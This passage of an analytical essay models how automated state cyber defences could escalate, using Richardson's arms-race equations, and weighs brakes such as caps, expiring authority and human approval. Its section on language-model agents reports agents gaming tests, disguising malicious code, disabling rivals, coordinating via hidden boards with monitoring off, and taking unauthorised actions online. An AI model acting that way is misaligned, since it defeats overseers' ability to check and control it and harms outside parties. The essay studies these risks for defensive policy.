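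| Feature | Book prices, 2011 | Share crash, 2010 | Welchia, 2003 | Device botnets, from 2016 | State cyber defence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Yes | Yes, through volume and price | No | Only through the operators | Only if both sides' programs strike outside their own networks |
| Loop gain | 1.27 | Volume loop probably below one; price loop rose as buyers left | None | Unmeasured | Unknown |
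| Time for one reply | Hours | Seconds to a minute | No replies | Days or weeks | Minutes with prepared access, otherwise weeks or more |
| Similarity of the programs | Two different rules | Many similar strategies | Identical copies | Variants of shared code | Secret between states; many copies on one side |
| Shared infrastructure | Amazon | One futures exchange, many share exchanges | Windows and the internet | The same devices | The internet, cloud companies, third countries' computers |
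| What each side can see | The rival's exact price | Prices and volumes | Whether a machine answers | Whether a device is open | Its own damage, often not the attacker |
| Natural damping | None | Buyers, until they left | Owners who patched | Fewer free devices to find | Human restraint, failed attacks |
| Limits on supply | None | Buy orders | Vulnerable machines | Vulnerable devices | Prepared access |
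| Reversibility | Complete | Most of the price fall, few of the trades | Networks recovered within days | A restart removed early Mirai but did not repair BrickerBot's damage | High for a block, low for destroyed data |
| Who can halt it | Either seller, or Amazon | Each exchange, in its own market | Each network's owner | Owners, internet providers, police | Each state, for its own programs |

The features do not matter equally, so counting the matching cells would be misleading. Without a closed loop, there is no loop gain, and a fast reply cannot contribute to a runaway interaction.

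### Where a loop between states could close

A loop between states would require them to connect their defences to automatic counterattacks, and no public evidence shows that any state has done this. In the 2026 conference paper *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly warn of "flash wars" too fast for human oversight, but write that fully autonomous cyber warfare between AI systems is not a current capability.

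Shared infrastructure could create loops that no government designed. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews the automation of telecommunications networks, where separate programs may manage radio settings, energy use and cloud capacity. One program might add capacity to speed up traffic while another removes it to save energy. Each decision is reasonable, but together they can make the service worse. Belter and Głąbowski found no unified way to check that such programs will work safely together. Such trouble starts inside one side's own systems, as in Caton's "Self Inflicted" future. It would matter between states if a defence mistook the resulting outage for an attack and struck back.

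### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race between two nations with a pair of equations. In slightly changed notation, they are

d*x*/d*t* = *k y* − α *x* + *p*

d*y*/d*t* = *l x* − β *y* + *q*

Here *x* and *y* are the two nations' levels of armament. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each reacts to the other's arms, and α and β measure the cost and fatigue that hold each nation back. The constants *p* and *q* are grievances, which are positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one.

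If *y* stayed fixed, *x* would settle at (*k*/α) *y* + *p*/α. The first nation's reaction factor is therefore *k*/α, the second's is *l*/β, and the loop gain is *kl*/αβ. Richardson's condition for a stable balance, αβ > *kl*, is the same as a loop gain below one.

If the gain is above one, even two contented nations can build up arms without limit, provided they start above the balance point. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness. Richardson also tried equations in which each nation reacts only to the gap between its own arms and its rival's. In these equations, arms levels always settle, so a rule to match an opponent is much safer than a rule to exceed each of its moves.

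Richardson tested the main equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Each year's increase was about 0.73 times the amount by which spending exceeded £195 million. That excess grew from about £4 million to £94 million, more than doubling each year.

The fit looks impressive but rests on four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that spending can also grow exponentially for domestic reasons, or because both countries are arming against a third. Later studies found limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

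Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This is a serious limitation when modelling governments, which sometimes deliberate, but less so when modelling response rules. That may be why a weak theory of arms races is still useful for studying automated replies.

### Two states and twenty responses

Suppose that State A's program does one unit of harm to State B, such as disabling one system. B's program overestimates the harm by 10 percent and answers with 1.1 times what it perceives. A's program follows the same rule. Each response is then 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the last, and after *n* responses the harm done by a single action is

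*H*ₙ = *H*₀ × 1.21ⁿ

A full loop contains two responses, so the loop gain is 1.21², or about 1.46. The table shows how the result depends on the rule and on how accurately each side measures harm.

| Each side answers with | Overestimate of harm | Each response relative to the last | Harm of the 20th response relative to the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times what it perceives | 10% | 1.21 | 45 times |
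| 1.1 times what it perceives | None | 1.10 | 6.7 times |
| 0.95 times what it perceives | 10% | 1.045 | 2.4 times |
| 0.8 times what it perceives | 10% | 0.88 | 8% |

The third row is the most worrying for a government that thinks it has been careful. Both sides intend to answer with slightly less than they received, and a review of either program would confirm this. The exchange still grows because they overestimate the harm by enough to outweigh their intended restraint. If both sides overestimate harm by 10 percent, each must answer with less than about 91 percent of what it perceives for the exchange to shrink.

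In this model, 20 responses do the same harm whether they take 100 minutes, at five minutes each, or 20 days, at one day each, so speed affects only whether people can step in. If officials need an hour to understand the exchange and stop it, they can do so between two responses in the slow version, but the fast version will have gone through 12 responses and become nearly ten times as severe.

The exchange ends differently if the stock of targets is limited. Suppose each unit of harm uses up one prepared way into the opponent's systems, and A has 50 of them. A's first eight actions use about 43. The ninth would need 21 more, but fewer than seven are left, so A runs out 80 minutes after its first strike. If B also started with 50, it runs out slightly earlier, on its eighth action, because each of its replies is larger than the action it answers.

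Doubling A's stock to 100 would postpone the end by only two of its actions, or 20 minutes.

A state that runs out of prepared access to its opponent's networks can no longer reply in kind, which breaks the loop between the programs. The conflict may continue, though, because the state still has other weapons. Scarcity had the opposite effect in the 2010 crash, where prices fell faster once the buy orders that had been slowing the fall ran out.

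### What the model leaves out

The model's strongest assumption is that the response factor is fixed. *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* (Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet, 2016) describes an experiment in which pairs of strangers took turns pressing on each other's fingers through linked levers and were told to return exactly the force they had felt. People tested alone with a robot had returned more force than they received when it was below 2 newtons and less when it was above. Pairs separated by a curtain did the same, and their exchanges settled at around 2 or 3 newtons even when they started at 10. When the partners could see each other, most returned much less, and the force quickly faded.

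The loop gain in this experiment was above one for weak forces and below one for strong ones. Shergill and colleagues had earlier observed forces escalating and predicted that the escalation would continue indefinitely, but they had not tested strong forces. Evidence about small exchanges can therefore be a poor guide to large ones. Governments may also become more cautious as the stakes rise, unlike a program that always multiplies by 1.1.

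The factor could also rise with the size of a clash, for example if large attacks crossed preset red lines. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a contest between attack and defence using equations related to Richardson's. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to containment from those that lead to a runaway. In a model like this, the same two defences could calm many small clashes but turn a larger one into a crisis.

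Slow reactions can cause trouble of their own. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let both nations act on information that is out of date by a time τ. For two identical nations with a loop gain below one, their stability condition simplifies to

τ < π / (2(α + *k*))

If α is 1 per day and *k* is 0.5 per day, a delay of more than about 25 hours turns a stable balance into growing swings, in which each side repeatedly overcorrects. This instability requires a delay in each nation's restraint as well as in its reaction to the other. If restraint worked at once, a loop gain below one would keep the balance stable however late the reaction. Similarly, a state that learns late how much damage its own cyber strikes have done may continue past the point where it meant to stop, so measuring damage faster can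 make a conflict safer even if faster retaliation makes it more dangerous.

The model also assumes that every blow provokes a reply and never prevents one. Healey and Jervis define stability as negative feedback, in which a push in one direction produces forces that push back. Strategists disagree about whether an active response dampens conflict in this way or amplifies it. According to Lawfare, supporters of "persistent engagement", the American approach of constantly contesting opponents' operations, might argue that cyber conflict is unstable because the United States has responded too little. A single response factor cannot represent both a counterattack that disables the machines A is using, which may well make A's next strike smaller, and one that mainly humiliates A's government, which may make it larger.

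The model also omits third countries. Smith points out that an arms race among three nations can be unstable even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose that each state responds with 0.6 times the total harm it receives, and that its response hits every other state in full, as a worm that crosses borders might. Between two states, each response is 0.6 times the last, so the exchange dies out. With three, each state receives two attacks and responds with 1.2 times the size of one of them, so the exchange grows even though every state follows the same rule as before.

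### What each side can see and stop

The booksellers' programs tracked each other's prices to the cent. A state can often measure the damage to its own systems accurately, but it may not know who caused it or whether the intruder came to spy or to destroy. A mistake about either would be a much larger error than overestimating the damage by 10 percent. For example, a program that treats spying as preparation for an attack could respond to an almost harmless intrusion by causing serious damage.

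Misidentifying the attacker can also weaken the loop, because a response that hits the wrong country doesn't reach the opponent's program. In the model, the exchange between A and B would shrink on average if more than 17 percent of each side's response missed the other, since 1.21 × 0.83 is about one. But the misdirected responses would harm bystanders, who might then respond themselves.

Two states have no regulator above them to halt a loop between them, but either government can break it without the other's consent. If one state stops responding, its reaction factor falls to zero, and so does the loop gain, though the opponent may continue to attack for reasons of its own. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, thousands of other accounts kept trading when one firm stopped. The difficulty for a government is mostly in noticing the loop in time and being willing to leave the last attack unanswered,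 the problem in Velez-Green's prisoner's dilemma.

A halt also does less good when harm is hard to undo. In the fast version of the model, the first action and the 20 responses together do 256 units of harm. Stopping the programs then doesn't restore the damaged systems. If some of those systems run hospitals or water supplies, a government may want to respond to the total harm long after the programs have stopped.

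### When the programs are language-model agents

A program with a fixed rule has a constant response factor, but an agent built on a language model chooses its response from what it reads, which may include the behaviour of other agents. Early simulations of international crises gave some reason for concern. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), every model tended to increase its nation's military capacity in every scenario, although disarmament was available and improved other scores. These were older models making choices in a game, but they followed the pattern Richardson's equations describe.

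Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which instructions accidentally put agents into a closed loop. Three copies of one model each had to translate the same software on a shared computer into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. Although nobody had told them to fight, they disabled rival accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. The conflict resembled the contest between the botnets, except that the agents wrote new countermeasures during the four-hour test instead of waiting weeks for an operator to do so.

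The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model. In most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict never settled, while 98 percent of trials with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some trials, a Mythos 5 agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Agents reached truces by leaving messages that explained their conflicting instructions, removing their malicious code and asking for a person to decide. Two states' agents would be less likely to manage this, because they would have no common employer to ask and each would have good reason to suspect that a friendly message was a trick.

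The agents on one side could also influence each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating on automated checks spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test.

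Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from the approval, since the share that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The rest may have come from having a method that worked, because 59 of 172 agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

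Agents were more likely to ignore a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 82 percent of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20 percent when the record left the cheat unlabelled. A defence system with a similar weakness might ignore an objection if it had already logged a forbidden strike as a success. Like the faulty test, such a log would record that the strike worked, but not whether anyone had permitted it.

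Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted to be always honest. Among the remaining 191, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, a factor of about 1.4 a round. Warnings from the honest agents held it at 12 percent.

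Copying cannot explain all of this growth. Only six agents could see the planted cheat in the first round, but about 21 of the 191 (11 percent) cheated. Vaid found in a separate experiment that some agents also cheated after seeing honest teammates fail, which could account for part of the difference. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second one.

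These experiments suggest how a defence's response factor could rise during a clash without anybody changing its code. Suppose that agents that obey their limits respond with 0.8 times the harm they perceive, agents that overstep respond with twice the harm they perceive, and both overestimate harm by 10 percent. If every agent on both sides obeys, each response is 0.88 times the last, and the exchange shrinks. If 30 percent overstep, each response is 1.28 times the last, and the exchange grows. It starts to grow when more than about 9 percent overstep. Nobody has measured how often defensive agents would overstep, but testing one agent alone would not detect any increase caused by agents copying each other.

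Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks, and gave the agents no opponent. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Language-model agents therefore do not inevitably copy cheats, but a state would have to test teams of agents running the particular model it used.

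Similar behaviour has occurred outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving mathematical theorems. One found a way to change what a theorem's symbols meant, so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for techniques.

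A cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is closer to conflict. Will Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents shared methods through a hidden message board, and that one reasoned it should continue because its peers were. OpenAI had turned off monitoring for the test. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group changed their behaviour.

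Similar agents can also amplify a response without influencing one another. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. A thousand copies of one defensive agent might all respond to a single false alarm at the same moment. Wang and Saxena's simulated traders crashed a market when they all acted on one fake headline. Similarity among one side's agents makes its first reply larger, even if the opponent's programs are completely different.

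### Do the cases understate or overstate the danger?

The cases probably understate the risk of flash escalation. Neither bookseller was trying to hurt the other, whereas an enemy can study a defence and provoke it on purpose. Most of the damage in the cases was also easier to reverse. The two-state exchange ends when the supply of ways into networks runs out, but agents that find new ones could remove that limit. An article in War on the Rocks compares positive feedback in a crisis to driving on ice with poor tyres, when a tiny movement of the wheel can send the car out of control.

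The lack of escalation from cyber conflict to armed attack is only partly reassuring, because people made the decisions. An Atlantic Council article adapted from Healey and Jervis's paper attributes this restraint partly to tacit upper limits, which countries understand they cannot cross without risking war. A program could respect such a limit only if it were defined in terms the program could measure, and governments have mostly left these limits unstated. The article also warns that cyber conflict is intensifying and that the restraint may not last.

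The comparison may overstate the danger, partly because of how the cases were selected. Writers chose the book price and the 2010 crash because they ran away, and loops that settle rarely attract attention. Two of the four cases in the table did not involve a closed loop between programs. States also face obstacles that the booksellers did not, since an attack can fail and prepared access runs out. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* argues that cyber conflicts will remain relatively minor and that cyber options can offer a way to de-escalate during a crisis. In the model, that would mean a response factor below one.

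The second argument is the stronger one for the defences that states are publicly known to run at the end of 2026, because these act automatically only within the states' own networks. It would be considerably weaker if two rivals let their programs strike each other without human approval. Past restraint would then be poor evidence of the loop gain, which would depend on rules that neither side could see in full and on agents whose behaviour might change during the exchange. A government could still keep its own response factor low, but it would have to allow for errors in measuring harm, which it could not find by reading its own code.

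## Which brakes a state could build into its own systems

Two states have no intermediary between them like CME Group in the E-mini market, so a government that wants a brake has to build it into its own systems. The brake has to work even if the opponent has none.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) and its announcement (CISA, 2026) describe most of the options. Six agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued the guidance jointly, and CISA, an American cyber defence agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers an organisation's own AI agents and warns that interactions between agents can become unstable, but it does not consider two opposing defences that react to each other. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an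 automatic counterattack. The advice is not binding, and the US Army has asked for the attack tool ECHOTRIBBLE even though the NSA helped to write the guidance.

The other document, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), is a framework from August that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. It sorts groups of agents by how much authority their owners share. Two rival states would belong in its "open environments", where nobody sets common rules and the safest assumption is that any unknown agent is hostile. The framework cites the 2010 crash as a case of programs destabilising a market together, but the two remedies it lists, forced delays and circuit breakers, are for whoever runs the shared environment to impose. It also lists hard limits that one operator can put on its own agents.

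The framework covers organisations, not states, and does not discuss counterattacks. According to the framework, no single operator can halt a failure spreading through shared infrastructure. However, either of two states can end an exchange of replies by stopping its own.

### Smaller replies and thresholds

A state can adopt a rule, without its opponent's agreement, to answer with less harm than it received. This may not stop escalation, just as profnath's undercutting did not stop the book price from rising. If the opponent answers with 1.5 times the harm it receives, the state has to answer with less than 0.67 times what it receives to keep the exchange from growing. If the state also overestimates the harm it received by 10 percent, it has to aim for less than about 0.61 times. It will not know the opponent's multiplier in advance.

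A state could limit each automatic reply to at most half as much harm as its own previous one. All its replies together would then do less than twice the harm of the first, whatever the opponent does. An opponent that simply multiplies what it receives will shrink its replies too. But one that keeps attacking for its own reasons will soon face almost no automatic reply, so a person needs to be able to reset the limit.

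A program that ignores attacks below a set threshold would keep minor intrusions and many false alarms from starting an exchange. But if it answers attacks above the threshold in full, a slightly larger attack takes the reply from nothing to full strength, as the red lines do in Velez-Green's scenario. A program can avoid this jump by answering only the part of an attack that exceeds the threshold.

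Suppose B adopts such a rule with a threshold θ, while both sides still overestimate harm by 10 percent and use a factor of 1.1. If A does harm *h*, B replies with 1.1 × (1.1*h* − θ), and A's next action does

*h*′ = 1.21 × (1.21*h* − 1.1θ) = 1.46*h* − 1.33θ

This is less than *h* whenever *h* is below about 2.9θ. B can therefore make small clashes die out without A's cooperation, though larger ones still grow. An attacker could keep every intrusion just under the threshold. Adding up the harm over a week would catch that, but a single reply to the week's total would bring back the sudden jump.

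### Caps, expiry dates and staged release

A cap limits how many actions a program may take or how many targets it may hit. It has to be able to block the next action, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do. It also has to be outside the AI model. Britain's NCSC gave this advice after several incidents with AI agents, in interim guidance that Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency told organisations not to "rely on prompting alone" and to deny agents network access by default.

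An incident that summer shows what AI agents can do without a technical barrier. On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents. It had run the same hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which is fast for people but slower than the five-minute replies in the two-state model.

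Hard limits outside the model worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, but a cap can fail if it limits the wrong quantity, as CME Group's cap on single orders did in 2010. A cap of ten targets per agent would likewise let a thousand agents hit 10,000 targets, so the cap should apply to the agents' combined total. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right limits is difficult.

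The number of targets is also a poor measure of how much harm each strike does. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, would therefore add a list of actions a program may take by itself and a list of equipment it may never alter. In their example, a program defending a power grid could isolate part of the computer network but not change the settings of protection relays, which disconnect faulty lines.

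A program's authority to counterattack needs to expire quickly compared with the length of the exchange it is meant to limit. The Welchia worm's expiry date came months too late. If each side replies every ten minutes, an hour's authority allows about six counterattacks and ten minutes' authority about one.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving agents credentials that expire when the job is complete. This is safer than trusting a program to delete itself, because the state's own systems refuse access once the credentials expire. But it does not help with an agent that has broken into an enemy's network and no longer needs those credentials. ECHOTRIBBLE has to work on systems with no outside connection, where its operators could not send it a command to stop. The NCSC advises being able to "pull the plug" by cutting an agent off from the network and from the model that runs it, but this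 would not stop such an agent either, so each copy would need a built-in timer to shut it down.

At the deadline, a program should stop a counterattack but keep a block in place until a person has looked at it, because lifting the block automatically could let the intruder back in.

Staged release means acting on a few machines, checking the result, then moving on to more. The FBI's PlugX operation allowed this, and Welchia did not. The Australian Signals Directorate wants AI used in cyber defence to gain autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The NCSC suggests running agents during office hours first, when more people are watching.

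Testing can miss faults that appear only at full scale, as Welchia's traffic did. The Five Eyes agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation. A state's own trials also leave out the real opponent. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against plausible stand-ins, which a state could build alone. They consider this less reliable than a joint test with the other side's agents, but rival militaries are unlikely to agree to a joint test.

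### Automatic at home, approved abroad

The most useful brake may be a rule that lets a program act by itself on the state's own networks but requires a person's approval before it acts on anyone else's. This would prevent the closed loop in the 2015 scenario, because B's defences could not attack A's infrastructure without that approval.

Both documents support something close to this rule. Reid and colleagues suggest automating low-risk, reversible actions and having people review irreversible or external ones. They note that an organisation cannot undo an action alone once its effects have reached someone else's systems. The Five Eyes agencies want human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, and suggest approval checkpoints where an agent would send traffic out of its network. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is needed. Just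 Security attributes the lack of serious escalation from past cyber operations partly to human operators being in charge.

Suppose an intruder's program doubles the number of computers it controls every six minutes, and B's defence detects it on four computers. If B waits an hour for approval to isolate them, the program will be on 4,096. If the defence immediately cuts off the group of 100 computers that contains those four, the intruder gets at most 100, about 4,000 fewer.

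False alarms will sometimes trigger automatic isolation. If staff need an hour to check and reconnect the group, each false alarm loses 100 computer-hours. If cleaning an infected computer takes it out of use for an hour, isolation saves more computer time than it loses unless there are more than about 40 false alarms for each real intrusion. Cleaning often takes longer, which would make isolation more worthwhile. A hospital ward's computers would need a stricter rule than an office's. Isolation also has to be complete, because a single infected computer outside the group could grow to 1,024 infected computers within the hour.

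Speed helps a counterattack much less than it helps isolation. Once isolation has worked, disabling A's server an hour earlier saves none of B's computers. If isolation has failed, a quick strike helps only if the intruder's program depends on that server, B has identified the server correctly and A has no spare. A worm that spreads by itself, as Blaster did, would keep spreading even with the server disabled. But automatic counterattacks on both sides could make the exchange nearly ten times as severe within that hour, as in the two-state model.

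B's programs could still use the hour to trace the attack and prepare a strike, so that the person who decides whether to launch it does not have to wait for the preparation. The case for an immediate counterattack is stronger if one server is attacking many networks that B cannot isolate, such as those of private companies. Even then, B could first ask internet providers to block the server, which is easier to reverse than a counterattack.

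Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that isolating a substation in one country could disrupt a neighbour's grid and look hostile. They would require a program to restrict itself and call a person if it has run too long, its confidence is too low, or the risk or the effects on outsiders exceed a set limit. They also want operators to notify neighbours who might be affected. Their grid scenario is invented, but electricity networks cross borders, so B would have to work out the effects on neighbours before letting a program isolate anything on its grid.

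Reid and colleagues describe how approval can also become a formality when reviewers face so many requests that they start to approve them by reflex. They suggest slowing the program down when requests exceed what the reviewers can handle, and planting requests known to be bad to see whether anyone refuses them. A military could run that test without an opponent's cooperation.

### Logs that the agents cannot change

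A state can use a complete log to check whether its other limits are working, although the log does not stop anything by itself. For example, staff could compare the harm a program logged with the damage they later measured, and lower the program's response factor if it had overestimated the harm.

The log has to be in one place and one format before a clash begins, or piecing events together could take months, as it did for share trading after the 2010 crash. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend linking every action to the event that caused it, the data the program used and the assessment it made. The Five Eyes agencies recommend denying agents write access to the logs. In one of their hypothetical examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

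A state's log covers only its own half of the exchange. The state could show its opponent part of the log as evidence that a strike was a mistake, but the opponent might not believe it. Signing the log cryptographically would not resolve the doubt, because a signature commits the signer to the record without proving that the action happened, as Reid and colleagues note in a business setting. Sharing the log of a counterattack could also reveal how the state got into the opponent's systems.

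The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to attribute, for example by including identifying information. This could help an opponent recognise a malfunctioning defensive program and contact its owner. Governments could reasonably be asked to label programs that scan or block, but few would label a covert attack.

### Could an attacker exploit the brakes?

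An attacker who knows about a brake can plan around it. If B's defence may isolate only 20 groups of computers an hour, A can use up that allowance with 20 false alarms and then begin the real attack. If B needs an hour to approve a counterattack, A can act for that hour without facing one. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a human review step can be a safeguard and still put its owner at a structural disadvantage against a faster opponent.

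If B removed the cap, A could use false alarms to make B disconnect its entire network. In advice on AI for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that relying on untrusted inputs and automated actions without adequate safeguards can open new routes for attack. With the cap, B loses at most 20 groups of computers to false alarms before a person has to decide. B can also keep separate caps for blocking and for counterattacks, so that using up one does not disable the other.

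Keeping the exact limits secret helps. Reid and colleagues advise hiding the conditions that trigger a circuit breaker so that agents do not learn to game them. B could also vary its limits at random. But it may want to publicize its general rule of never counterattacking automatically, since an opponent that knows this has less reason to automate its own reply. A might not believe B, and B would have no easy way to prove that it follows the rule.

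The delay in approving a counterattack matters less if isolation is already automatic, because A cannot spread freely during the hour. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that limits make speed possible, since a commander who cannot limit an autonomous system cannot use it with confidence. This is a good argument for caps and lists of permitted targets, but it does not show that a military can always safely wait for approval.

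Waiting would harm B most if A's attack also cut off the access B had prepared to A's networks. B might then lose its chance to reply in kind, and Healey and Jervis expect fear of such a loss to speed up escalation in a crisis. B could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by keeping access to several unrelated networks. Even if it lost that access, B could still respond by other means, as the United States did after the SolarWinds intrusion.
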